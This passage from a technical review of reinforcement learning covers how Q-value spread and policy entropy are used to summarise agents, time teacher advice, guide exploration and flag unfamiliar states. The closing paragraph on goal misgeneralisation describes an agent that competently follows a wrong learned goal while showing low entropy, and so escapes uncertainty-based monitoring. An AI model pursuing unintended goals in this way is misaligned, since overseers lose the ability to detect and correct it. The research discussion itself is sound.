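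The highest-scoring states often look alike, so a summary of a Pac-Man agent might consist of five ghost chases. The 50-state gap in HIGHLIGHTS keeps clips from overlapping, but they can still repeat the same scene. Amir and Amir made a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state's spread only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose the summary holds several ghost chases with spreads between 80 and 90 and one power pellet with a spread of 40. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pellet with a new ghost chase with a spread of 88, because the pellet has the lowest spread. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV could replace only the chase most similar to the new one, so the pellet would stay.

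This requires a measure of similarity. Huang and colleagues grouped states by their activations in the last hidden layer of the policy network, then took the highest-scoring state from each group. This is convenient for images, where comparing pixels works badly. However, if the network has not learned to tell two situations apart, they will fall into the same group and the viewer will see only one of them.

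Another weakness of HIGHLIGHTS is that it can miss peaks in the spread, because it selects clips during a single pass through the games. As a ghost approaches, the first state with a high enough spread enters the summary and makes the next 50 states ineligible. The clip ends ten states after that first state, so it misses a peak that comes 20 states after it. Someone who has stored the complete recordings can avoid this by selecting the highest peaks first.

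A single frame rarely shows whether an action was sensible, so viewers need context. A HIGHLIGHTS clip contains 29 states before the important one and ten after it. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that viewers of such clips sometimes could not tell which part to watch, so they made the video fade in before the key moment and fade out after it.

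### Picking the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. In the first study, 40 people watched video summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the score, and chose which agent should play for them. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. For comparison, the same people also judged summaries made of random clips and summaries made of the first clips from the agent's play.

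The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If people had been right 60% of the time with random clips, they would have been right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

The larger of these figures partly reflects a poor baseline. The best agent took more risks early in the game, and viewers who saw only its first clips often judged it reckless. HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent.

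A second study, with 48 people, gave stronger results. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with basic HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat basic HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Many participants explained that choice by citing a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. Others had seen the stronger agent eat ghosts.

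People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the first study, people judged the middle pair more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips, but no more confidently. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers do not know what a summary has left out. Asking people whether a summary was informative is therefore a poor substitute for testing their judgement.

These agents computed Q-values as weighted sums of seven features, so the studies provide little evidence about the noisier Q-values of a deep network. But they do show that a good ranking helps people choose between agents that differ in skill.

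### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues asked whether critical states also help a person supervise a policy. They reasoned that the person does not need to intervene in a state they don't consider critical. If the person considers a state critical and the policy also identifies it as critical, the policy can continue, provided the person has watched it act correctly in similar states. If the person considers a state critical but the policy does not identify it as critical, the person should take control.

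Their first study used Pong, with 72 people in six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand, with at most one error in each set. The sixth was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Everyone then decided whether to take control in each of six situations, two of which were truly critical.

Compared with people who saw a faultless set, those whose set showed the policy making a wrong move trusted it less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). These ratings did not fall significantly when the set left out a critical state or included one that was not critical. People in those groups took control somewhat more often in the two critical situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

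Almost half of the people who saw a faultless set still intervened needlessly, taking control in a critical situation like those in which they had watched the policy succeed.

The second study used two neural-network policies for highway driving, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640 respectively, but the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people judged both policies after seeing either ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute recording of each.

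People then rated how likely they were to take control in seven critical situations. Only those who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001), and the effect of policy quality differed significantly between the groups (interaction p = 0.005). The group that had seen critical states also reported more trust in the better policy, but the difference was not significant in follow-up tests. The selected states contained some useful clues for viewers, since two of those shown for the worse policy were false positives and its critical states generally came from simpler traffic.

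The same group was less inclined than the others to take control from either policy. Less supervision is welcome for the better policy, but the worse one fails in two of the seven situations and needs supervision. The researchers chose these seven situations, and with a different selection, two policies whose crash rates differ by only 9% might have been much harder to tell apart.

### Evidence that the agent selects

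All of these summaries rely on the agent's own scores, so they leave out any state that the agent wrongly scores as unimportant. If a car has not learned that red lights are critical, the viewer may see ten sensible reactions to other cars and no red light. In the Pong study, a missing state was the kind of error that did not lower people's trust.

Viewers cannot conclude much when a situation is missing from the selection. Huang and colleagues showed ten of the 1,000 states that passed the cut. A red light might be missing because the policy gave it a low score, because another state represented its cluster, or because none occurred in the recording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that spotting such gaps puts a heavy burden on the viewer.

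The problem is probably worst for weak agents, which a summary most needs to expose. In the first Pac-Man study, people rated HIGHLIGHTS as significantly more helpful than random clips only for the best agent. One explanation Amir and Amir offer is that the weaker agents had fewer skills to display. Another is that these agents' Q-values may have been too inaccurate to identify important states.

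Selecting by action probabilities can be similarly misleading. Sequeira and Gervasio compared 11 ways of choosing clips from Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. Three used only the entropy of the agent's past actions in each state, picking low-entropy moments, high-entropy moments or half of each. One agent played well, a second saw cars from so far away that it became too cautious, and a third was penalized so heavily for drowning that it never crossed the river. The analysis covered 77 people, who marked the parts of the screen where each agent needed practice. The table shows how far their answers diverged from where the agents actually lost lives, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference.

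| Moments shown | Good agent | Overcautious agent | Water-fearing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| High entropy | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Half low, half high entropy | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Half frequent, half rare states | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

People who watched clips of low-entropy moments judged the good agent accurately but badly misjudged the overcautious one. A mixture of common and rare states worked well for both. None of the 11 selections showed people accurately where the third agent lost its lives. Sequeira and Gervasio did not test Q-value spread, and they calculated entropy from action counts that included training as well as testing, so early exploration affected it. The result is still a reason not to show only the moments when an agent strongly prefers one action.

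Adding a few random states helps little, because a situation that takes up 1% of all steps has only about a 10% chance of appearing among ten random ones. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if the agents have different blind spots. Where a simulator is available, an expert can check more directly by listing the situations that ought to be critical, staging each one and measuring the signal. A low score at a red light then reveals the fault without anyone having to notice that a clip is missing.

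### Important moments and dangerous ones

A tester looking for crashes may want dangerous moments rather than important ones. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) give two examples of the difference in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. A car that follows another at a safe distance, with traffic on both sides, has one good action and several that cause a collision. The best-minus-average gap is large, although the situation is safe. Once a crash is unavoidable, the gap is small because all actions have similar Q-values, as in Pong after the ball has passed the paddle.

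Du and Driggs-Campbell measured the consequences with adaptive stress testing, in which a program controlled the eight cars nearest to a self-driving car on a simulated highway and searched for ways to make it crash. They tried three rewards to guide the search at each step: one based on the distance to the car ahead, the self-driving car's best-minus-average gap, and a score from a neural network trained on people's labels of dangerous situations.

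They judged each crash by the share of preceding moments that broke a set of mathematical rules for safe driving. This share was only slightly higher with the Q-value gap as the reward than with distance. The median rose from 21% to 32% with the network trained on human labels, but only in one of two starting positions. The comparison slightly favours the human labels, because that reward switched to distance whenever the network's prediction was uncertain, and the Q-value reward had no such fallback.

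The right selection therefore depends on the test. A test that injects faults, such as a jammed control, should do so where the gap is large, because the Q-values there predict that a wrong action would lose the most reward. To find the agent's own failures, a tester could instead search the recordings for sharp drops in the highest Q-value and examine the moments just before them. In Pong, this would find the last moves before a missed ball. It would give little warning of a crash that the Q-values did not predict, since they would stay high until the end.

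### Where the agent is heading

States with a large spread may also reveal little about what an agent is trying to achieve. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) propose showing "strategic states", which act as intermediate goals. Their method groups states that the policy is likely to move between. Within each group, it selects states that lie on many of the policy's most likely paths to other groups, favoring ones that are far apart. In a maze of four rooms, the groups roughly match the rooms, and the strategic states are the doorways.

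A doorway need not have a large Q-value spread, because an agent that steps the wrong way can usually turn back. Luss and colleagues compared the two selections on a small version of Pac-Man. One policy, which was penalized for eating the power pill, had learned to eat all the ordinary food. In its high-spread states, Pac-Man could eat the pill by mistake. These states show that the policy avoids the pill, but not that it aims to eat all the food. A second policy had learned to hunt the ghost, and in its high-spread states Pac-Man was fairly close to the ghost.

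This comparison consists of a few example boards. In their user study, Luss and colleagues compared strategic states with rules from a decision tree, not with HIGHLIGHTS. In the 32 responses that remained after they removed apparent duplicates, people identified the policy's goal more accurately from strategic states (p = 0.01), but the study cannot show that they would have done worse with HIGHLIGHTS. A high-spread state is still the better choice for checking whether a policy acts correctly when a mistake would greatly reduce the return.

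### Newer ways of choosing

Other researchers have changed the selection to suit the viewer's task. *I Don't Think So* (2021) proposes comparing two agents by showing states in which they would act differently. Their HIGHLIGHTS videos may look alike even if their abilities are very different, because both agents may escape from ghosts in their most important states.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, chose the examples that would best help a viewer work out the rest of the policy. This requires a model of how people generalise from examples. People in their study generalised differently in different settings, and summaries could work better when the model matched the way people generalised.

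Researchers have also used policy entropy to choose starting points for "what if" examples. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) pairs what an agent did with an alternative from the same state and gives the reward for each. Low entropy at the starting state was one of six criteria for selecting pairs. Giving it more weight was moderately associated with more informative examples, although the size of the difference in reward mattered most. The learner in this test was a neural network, so the result may not hold for people. The paper's printed formula has an extra minus sign, so copying it will select the states where the policy is most random.

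HIGHLIGHTS remains a common baseline. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses it in a study of ASQ-IT, a system that lets people ask to see particular kinds of behaviour while looking for an agent's faults. The paper gives several reasons for this choice, including that HIGHLIGHTS takes little compute and works in a highway simulator too complex for some other methods. Letting people ask avoids part of the problem of agent-selected evidence, since a viewer worried about red lights can request scenes with them, but it does not help with situations the viewer has not thought of.

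More recently, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with summaries written by a large language model. The model summarised each agent's behaviour from 50 episodes recorded in simple grid worlds and converted into text. People preferred the written summaries to the videos and identified agents from them at least as well.

This doesn't show that Q-value spread selects the wrong moments, because the written summaries draw on all 50 episodes and state the pattern outright, while a viewer of the videos has to infer it from a few clips. A language model's summary can describe behaviour that never happened, although an expert evaluation found no significant problem of this kind. A fairer test of the selection would show everyone videos of the same length and vary only the formula that ranks the states.

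## Deciding when a learning agent should get advice or stop exploring

A teacher that advises an agent during training must decide at every step whether to give advice, without knowing which states will come later, whereas someone compiling a summary can search complete recordings first. In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, the teacher sees the student's states and actions but not its Q-values, and can give only a fixed amount of advice. Advice may need to be limited because human students have limited patience, some settings restrict communication, and too much advice could slow down a student that differs greatly from its teacher.

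### The rule and its threshold

The simplest way to spend the budget is early advising, in which the teacher advises in every state until it has no advice left. This makes sense because the student knows least at the start. Importance advising adds a condition:

advise in state s if budget > 0 and I(s) ≥ t

Here I(s) is the spread of the teacher's Q-values and t is a threshold. With t = 0 the rule is the same as early advising, and a higher t saves advice for later.

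Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds, evenly spaced over the range of each teacher's spread, and reported the best one for each teacher and student. Picking the best threshold slightly favours importance advising over early advising, which has nothing to tune. The search also takes a lot of training, since one teacher and student will play 300,000 games if each threshold needs 30 training runs of 1,000 games.

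An easier way to choose a starting threshold is to calculate it from the advice budget. If 1,000 pieces of advice should last for 20 games of 1,000 steps, the teacher can advise in one state out of 20, so the threshold should be near the 95th percentile of the teacher's Q-value spread. That percentile should be calculated over states the student visits, because a beginner gets into different situations from a trained teacher.

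### Advice in Pac-Man and Mountain Car

Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man teachers could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, to students that trained for 1,000 games. The limit was 100 in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The students treated advice as a lucky exploratory move and learned from the reward that followed. The researchers paused training at regular intervals to test the students without advice, then compared the areas under the learning curves, averaged over at least 30 runs.

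Under two further rules, the teacher tries to save advice for mistakes. In mistake correcting, the student announces its next action, and the teacher advises only if the state is important and the action is wrong. In predictive advising, the teacher instead predicts the student's action with a classifier trained on the student's previous game.

In Pac-Man, importance advising did significantly better than early advising in four of six pairings of teacher and student. Mistake correcting did better than importance advising in all six. Predictive advising also did better than importance advising in the five pairings where the classifier predicted 79% to 86% of the student's moves correctly. In the sixth, where accuracy was 61%, it did slightly worse. The classifier was even less accurate in Mountain Car, at 44% to 59%, and importance advising did better than predictive advising in most pairings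 there.

*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) later repeated much of the Pac-Man comparison and reported average scores over 1,000 training games. One student used 16 simple features to represent the game, and the other used seven carefully designed ones, which allow a much higher score.

| Rule | 16-feature student: score | Games until budget ran out | 7-feature student: score | Games until budget ran out |
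|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,485 | – | 3,080 | – |
| Early advising | 1,910 | 2 | 3,113 | 2 |
| Importance advising | 2,027 | 10 | 3,162 | 30 |
| Mistake correcting | 2,086 | 20 | 3,430 | 240 |

Almost any advice helped the 16-feature student, and early advising produced about four fifths as much gain as importance advising. The 7-feature student gained only 82 points from importance advising but 350 from mistake correcting.

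Importance advising uses the spread in the teacher's Q-values to decide when to give advice, regardless of what the student already knows. In Pac-Man, that spread is large whenever a ghost closes in, even after the student has learned to run away. If the student already chooses correctly in 80% of important states, importance advising gives five pieces of advice, on average, for each mistake it corrects. Mistake correcting avoids the unnecessary advice, but it needs a student that can announce every move, which Fachantidis and colleagues consider unrealistic for a human player.

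Changing the importance formula would not remove the waste. *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) proposed the variance and the mean absolute deviation as alternatives to the spread. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the Q-values from their mean, and it gives less weight to extreme values than the variance does. In the earlier example with 21 actions, it is 18 for state A, where only one action is good, and 52 for state B, so it wrongly ranks B higher, as the variance does.

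### Good players and good teachers

The teacher also has to choose which action to recommend, and its Q-values can be a poor guide. They estimate the return if the teacher's policy is followed after the action, but the student will usually go back to its own policy. An action that helps only if nine more expert actions follow it may be bad advice for a beginner.

Fachantidis and colleagues compared six Pac-Man teachers that gave advice every fourth step, up to 1,000 times. Five had different discount factors (γ), and the sixth used R-learning, which compares rewards with their long-run average instead of discounting them. The agent with γ = 0.9 played best, averaging 3,634 points, and the R-learning agent played worst, averaging 2,493. Yet the R-learning agent was one of the two most helpful teachers and improved the scores of all five types of student. A teacher with γ = 0.2 significantly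 lowered the scores of a student with the same discount factor, so matching the two did not guarantee good advice either.

The two most helpful teachers also had the steadiest scores relative to their averages. Fachantidis and colleagues found a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.28 for both, compared with 0.33 for the best player. They then trained 30 teachers with identical settings and found that students' scores had a correlation of −0.3 with the teacher's coefficient of variation and 0.3 with the teacher's average score. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but the two are equally strong, so this is weak evidence for choosing a teacher by steadiness rather than average score.

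With a fixed threshold, a teacher may use up its advice budget on early states that barely pass and have none left for more important states later. Q-Teaching instead learns when to advise. The teacher learns the values of advising and of staying silent, given the state, the remaining budget and the student's progress. The reward for staying silent is zero. The reward for advising is the teacher's highest Q-value minus its Q-value for the student's intended action, or for the worst action if the intention is unknown.

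When the teacher did not know the student's intended actions, Q-Teaching produced average scores of 2,048 for the 16-feature student and 3,116 for the 7-feature student. A tuned threshold produced 2,027 and 3,162, and neither difference was significant. Q-Teaching therefore replaces the search for a threshold with 500 training sessions, but it has not been shown to allocate advice better.

### Sparing the teacher's attention

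A teacher that rarely gives advice may still have to watch the agent constantly. Amir and colleagues found that a teacher that corrected mistakes only in states above an importance threshold took about 90 Pac-Man games to use up its advice budget, compared with ten for a teacher that corrected every mistake. The selective teacher had to assess every state in those 90 games. That is a serious burden for a person, although its weight depends on the setting. The driver of a semi-autonomous car is present anyway, so the number of moments that demand attention matters most. An expert who visits a laboratory to train a robot may care more about how long the sessions last.

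The student can reduce this burden by deciding when to call the teacher. Besides the two rules based on the student's Q-value spread, Amir and colleagues tested a third, in which the student calls when the state is far from any it has visited. All three sped up learning compared with no advice. But after 200 games, students whose teacher corrected important mistakes averaged 3,056 points, while students under the next best of all the rules tested averaged 2,688.

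Asking for advice when the student's Q-value spread was large did not give significantly different results from asking when it was small, although the two rules never apply in the same state. The spread therefore seems to have been a poor guide to where advice would help, as the researchers had expected because the student's Q-values were noisy.

Amir and colleagues combined the two approaches. The student uses its own signal to decide when to call the teacher, and the teacher then uses its better Q-values to decide whether to advise. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs advice. These joint rules required less attention from the teacher than the teacher's rules alone, with similar gains in learning. Amir and colleagues measured attention by counting the states the teacher had to assess. Because both the student and the teacher were programs, the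 experiment did not measure how tiring the work would be for a person.

### Asking when entropy is high

Many new tasks have no trained teacher, but a general-purpose model may be able to give useful guidance. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to teach a much smaller student agent. The method, SAGE, queries the teacher only when the student's normalised policy entropy exceeds a threshold. The student has to learn to act alone because the teacher is expensive and will not be available after training.

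The threshold was 0.75 in five of the six main environments and 0.25 in the sixth, a card-matching game called CardMaze. If there are four actions and the three less probable ones are equally likely, the agent stops asking questions when the most probable action reaches a probability of about 0.65 with a threshold of 0.75, or about 0.93 with a threshold of 0.25.

The student carries out the suggested action, learns by imitation to make that action more likely, and uses the resulting rewards to improve its value estimates. The ordinary PPO update uses only actions the student chose itself, because PPO is designed for data generated by the policy it updates. When Bonetta and colleagues removed imitation, the student scored zero in CardMaze, even with a rule-based expert as the teacher.

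The table shows the average of the best scores from three training runs of 100,000 steps, with the agent tested without the teacher. The main teacher was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

| Environment | PPO without help | Teacher acting alone | SAGE | SAGE with rule-based expert | Steps with a new question to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.663 | 13.3% |
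| FrozenLake | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0.697 | 1.7% |
| EZPoints | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 10.000 | 1.2% |
| Fetch | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 0.456 | 2.7% |
| GoToDoor | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.268 | 1.5% |
| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 0.945 | 2.0% |

Advice from the vision-language model clearly helped only in CardMaze, which gives a reward only after five correct choices in a row from four cards. Random play achieves this once in 1,024 attempts, so occasional good advice can lead the student to a reward it would almost never find alone. In the other environments, the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and in LavaGap, which PPO could already solve, the advice lowered the score.

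Bonetta and colleagues did not compare SAGE with a student that asked the same number of questions at random or at the start of training. Most of SAGE's questions came early, so asking only at the start might have worked nearly as well. The experiment shows that a small amount of imperfect advice can help, but not that entropy identifies the best times to ask for it.

As with the Pac-Man teachers, a model's skill at a task did not determine how well it taught. Another model, Gemma3-27B, scored −3.4 acting alone in EZPoints, where the student builds a sum equal to 12 from two cards. That was far below Qwen's score, yet the student reached the maximum of 10 with Gemma's advice and scored zero with Qwen's. A teacher still needs some competence, since random advice reduced the LavaGap score to zero.

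### Confident and wrong

Bad advice can stop a student from asking for more. If the student imitates a wrong action, the probability of that action rises and the entropy falls. Once the entropy is below the threshold, the student no longer asks in that state or in similar ones, so the teacher cannot correct the error.

Bonetta and colleagues warn that a policy can become confident without becoming competent, and this may have happened on EZPoints. With Qwen as the teacher, the student almost stopped asking new questions early in training, although its final score was zero. The count of new questions somewhat understates how often the student was unsure, because SAGE stores the teacher's answers and reuses them when a state repeats, but Bonetta and colleagues attribute the decline in questions to falling entropy.

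To limit the harm from bad advice, SAGE weights each piece of advice by exp(A/τ), where A is the estimated advantage of the suggested action and τ is a constant. Advice that led to better results than expected therefore counts more. This brought no consistent improvement over imitating all advice equally. Early in training, the student's value estimates are too poor to distinguish good advice from bad. A simple safeguard would be to also ask the teacher at a small random share of the steps where the student is confident, and to check whether the teacher's answers and the rewards support the student's choices.

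### Exploring less where mistakes are costly

A learner can also use these signals without a teacher, to balance exploration (trying other actions) against exploitation (taking the action it currently rates highest) during training. Karino and colleagues make the agent exploit with probability 0.95 in the 10% of states with the highest variance of Q-values across actions, and explore as usual in the rest.

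The maze with a single safe cell between cliffs shows why this can help. Early in training, an ordinary agent acts randomly on about 90% of its steps. Half of the moves from the safe cell end in a fall, so the agent falls on about 45% of its visits there. If the agent has already learned the right move, the new rule cuts that rate to 2.5%, so the agent usually survives to explore the far side.

Karino and colleagues increased exploration in the other states so that both agents would explore about equally often overall. Across 100 runs per agent, the rule reduced the median number of steps to learn the shortest path from 22,815 to 6,450. It also led to higher scores in the Atari game Breakout for the last 97.5% of training, and on the walking robot Walker2d for the last 63%. On Walker2d it beat an agent that exploited just as often but at random moments, so the choice of states mattered, not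 just the amount of exploitation.

The rule depends on the learner's own Q-values, which can be wrong. If noise makes the variance of a state's Q-values high, the agent will usually repeat its current choice and try each of three alternatives on only about one visit in 80. Karino and colleagues report neither a benefit nor significant harm in environments without critical states. The rule also does not help an agent reach a critical state.

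### Choosing how far ahead to learn from

Spielberg and Azaria use criticality to decide how many real rewards an agent should count before it relies on a prediction. Many learning methods move Q(s(t), a(t)) towards a target of this form:

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹·r(t+n−1) + γⁿ·Q(s(t+n), a(t+n))

When n is small, information about a distant reward reaches earlier steps slowly because each update carries it back only a few steps. A larger n includes the results of more later decisions in the target, so one bad move near the end can make a good early move look bad.

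Their algorithm sets n separately for each state. It gives every state a criticality between 0 and 1, adds up the criticalities of the states that follow, and stops when the total reaches 1. If the next four states have criticalities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the total passes 1 at the fourth, so n = 4. The count therefore continues through states where the agent's choices hardly matter and ends near important decisions. If every state has the same criticality, n is constant and the algorithm has no advantage over an ordinary method with a well-chosen n.

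In a simple game of branching roads, the algorithm found the best route after about 1,000 episodes, compared with 6,000 for Q-learning. In a shooting game, it reached an average score of zero after about 100 episodes instead of 1,500. But people wrote the criticality functions for both games, assigning 1 to states with a real choice and 0 to the rest.

Spielberg and Azaria used Pong to compare a human-designed criticality function with one calculated from the variance of the agent's own Q-values. With the human-designed function, which was based on the ball's distance, the agent played as well as its computer opponent after about 3,500 games, roughly twice as fast as a double deep Q-network. With Q-value variance, most of that advantage disappeared, and the agent did only slightly better than one that always waited for the final result. The averages cover just five runs, but they suggest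 that most of the benefit came from human knowledge of the game.

One possible cause is the scaling. Spielberg and Azaria divided each variance by the largest one seen so far, so a single extreme estimate can shrink every other value. If typical states then have a criticality of 0.05, the algorithm will count about 20 rewards before it stops, even if the agent makes several important decisions in that time.

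### Where five pieces of advice go

The invented episode below has 12 steps, and the teacher may advise up to five times. The last column is the teacher's estimate of how much worse the student's intended move is than the best one.

| Step | Teacher's spread | Student's spread | Student's intended move | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Wrong | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | Right | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | Right | 0 |
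| 4 | 5 | 10 | Wrong | 2 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | Wrong | 70 |
| 6 | 70 | 65 | Right | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 55 | Wrong | 5 |
| 8 | 85 | 75 | Right | 0 |
| 9 | 60 | 20 | Wrong | 40 |
| 10 | 75 | 70 | Wrong | 75 |
| 11 | 95 | 15 | Wrong | 80 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | Right | 0 |

The teacher treats a state as important if the Q-value spread is at least 50. The student treats a state as important if the spread is above 50, and takes a spread below 30 as a sign that it is unsure. For predictive advising, suppose the classifier misjudges the student at steps 3 and 10. To keep the comparison simple, assume the states stay the same whatever the teacher does.

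| Rule | Steps with advice | Loss avoided | Advice left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early advising | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 75 | 0 |
| Importance advising | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 110 | 0 |
| Correcting every mistake | 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 120 | 0 |
| Correcting important mistakes | 5, 9, 10, 11 | 265 | 1 |
| Predictive advising | 3, 5, 9, 11 | 190 | 1 |
| Student asks when its spread is large | 3, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 80 | 0 |
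| Student asks when its spread is small | 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 | 115 | 0 |
| Student calls when unsure, teacher corrects important mistakes | 5, 9, 10, 11 | 265 | 1 |

Importance advising uses three of its five pieces of advice on moves the student already had right, leaving none for steps 10 and 11. Correcting every mistake wastes three on errors that have almost no effect. The joint rule does as well as correcting important mistakes, and the teacher watches nine states instead of 12.

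At step 10 the student strongly prefers a wrong move, so it would not call for help. The joint rule catches this mistake only because the teacher is still watching after its advice at step 9. If the student had made the same mistake at step 8, the teacher would not have been watching.

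## Detecting unfamiliar situations and coming failures in deployed agents

A trained agent can encounter states that its training did not cover, for example when someone rearranges the kitchen where a robot works. A supervisor would want the agent to ask for help in such states, and the triggers that take the least compute are a small Q-value spread and high policy entropy. These signals catch some failures, but they can also show a strong preference in states the agent never trained on, and in several games asking for help at random moments worked at least as well.

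### Why the outputs need not flatten

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the states in the training data, and the network applies the same weights to any other state it receives. The usual objectives do not constrain the outputs for those other states, so the Q-values there need not be close together and the action probabilities need not be nearly equal.

Suppose the last layer of a Pong agent calculates Q(up) − Q(down) as 2x, where x is an internal feature that measures how far the ball is above the paddle. On the normal screens seen in training, x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the two Q-values never differ by more than 1. A corrupted screen might produce x = 3 and a difference of 6. A softmax with a temperature of 1 would then give moving up a probability of 0.998, only because of how the weights happen to respond to the noise.

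Policy entropy is an imperfect warning of unfamiliar states because it can fall in states the agent has never seen. A new policy acts almost randomly everywhere, and training lowers its entropy in the states the agent visits. Entropy would be an ideal warning if it stayed high everywhere else, but an update on one batch of screens also changes the network's output on others, as the experiments on policy churn showed.

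### Five networks

Several networks together can provide information that one network cannot. In this invented example, five networks have trained separately on the same task, and each predicts how much better going left is than going right. A negative number means right is better.

| State | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
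| Familiar | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 1.16 |

The first network predicts a difference of 1.0 in both states, so its Q-value spread is the same in each. The standard deviation across networks distinguishes the two states because the networks started from different random weights and their predictions converged only where there was training data.

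The result depends on whether the spread is taken before or after averaging across networks. With two actions, a network's spread is the absolute difference between their Q-values. Averaging the five spreads gives 1.00 in the familiar state and 1.04 in the unfamiliar one, which hides the networks' disagreement about which action is better. Averaging the Q-values first and then taking the spread gives 0.2 in the unfamiliar state, which makes the choice look unimportant, although every network predicts that the wrong action would lower the return by about 1. To measure disagreement, one should compare the signed difference between the same two actions across networks.

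In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) tested ensembles on value-based agents in two small environments, which they altered by increasing amounts after training. Their ensembles had ten output layers, or heads, on top of shared hidden layers, and the variance of the heads' predictions measured epistemic uncertainty. Detection was reliable and improved as the environment moved further from training. Higher uncertainty also coincided with lower reward. They also tested concrete dropout, which takes less compute. It runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies, but it failed in these tests. Other methods of this kind may not fail, since *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that switching off random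 weights instead of units sometimes works better.

Sedlmeier and colleagues set their alarm threshold at the average uncertainty on training data plus one standard deviation. If the uncertainties followed a normal distribution, this rule would flag 16% of familiar states. Setting the threshold at a high percentile of those uncertainties instead would let the user control the false-alarm rate directly.

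### Entropy on new levels

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) reported the main test of the raw signal for policy-gradient agents in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin at the right-hand end of the level. They trained 40 policies with PPO, each on four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum reward. Each of these then played its four training levels and newly generated ones.

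The researchers tested whether the policy's entropy could separate the two sets of screens. For comparison, they fitted three detectors to the familiar screens without using the policy. One was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild familiar images and rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, learn to distinguish real data from artificial outliers. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar screen scores higher than a random familiar one (0.5 for guessing).

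| Detector | Median AUC over eight policies |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy after the first training update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Policy entropy after full training | 0.63 |

The fully trained policy, the one an operator would deploy, had the lowest median AUC, with values ranging from 0.52, which is almost guessing, to 0.76. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general visual features and later concentrates on those that matter for reward. One could save an early copy of the policy as a monitor, but after a single update that copy has had little training, so its entropy may reflect what the screens look like more than what the agent has learned. Bonetta and colleagues cite work by Sedlmeier and colleagues in support of using entropy to trigger advice, but in this experiment the support comes from the early copy.

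An unfamiliar level is also not necessarily dangerous, since the agent may get through it with the same running and jumping. A detector with a perfect AUC for unfamiliar levels would still trigger requests for help in many levels that the agent could finish alone.

### When the coin moves

An agent can also fail while appearing fully competent. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers introduced a partner that took the worst possible order, the agent competently followed it. The learned goal still determined which actions to take, so the agent's policy entropy could easily have stayed low.

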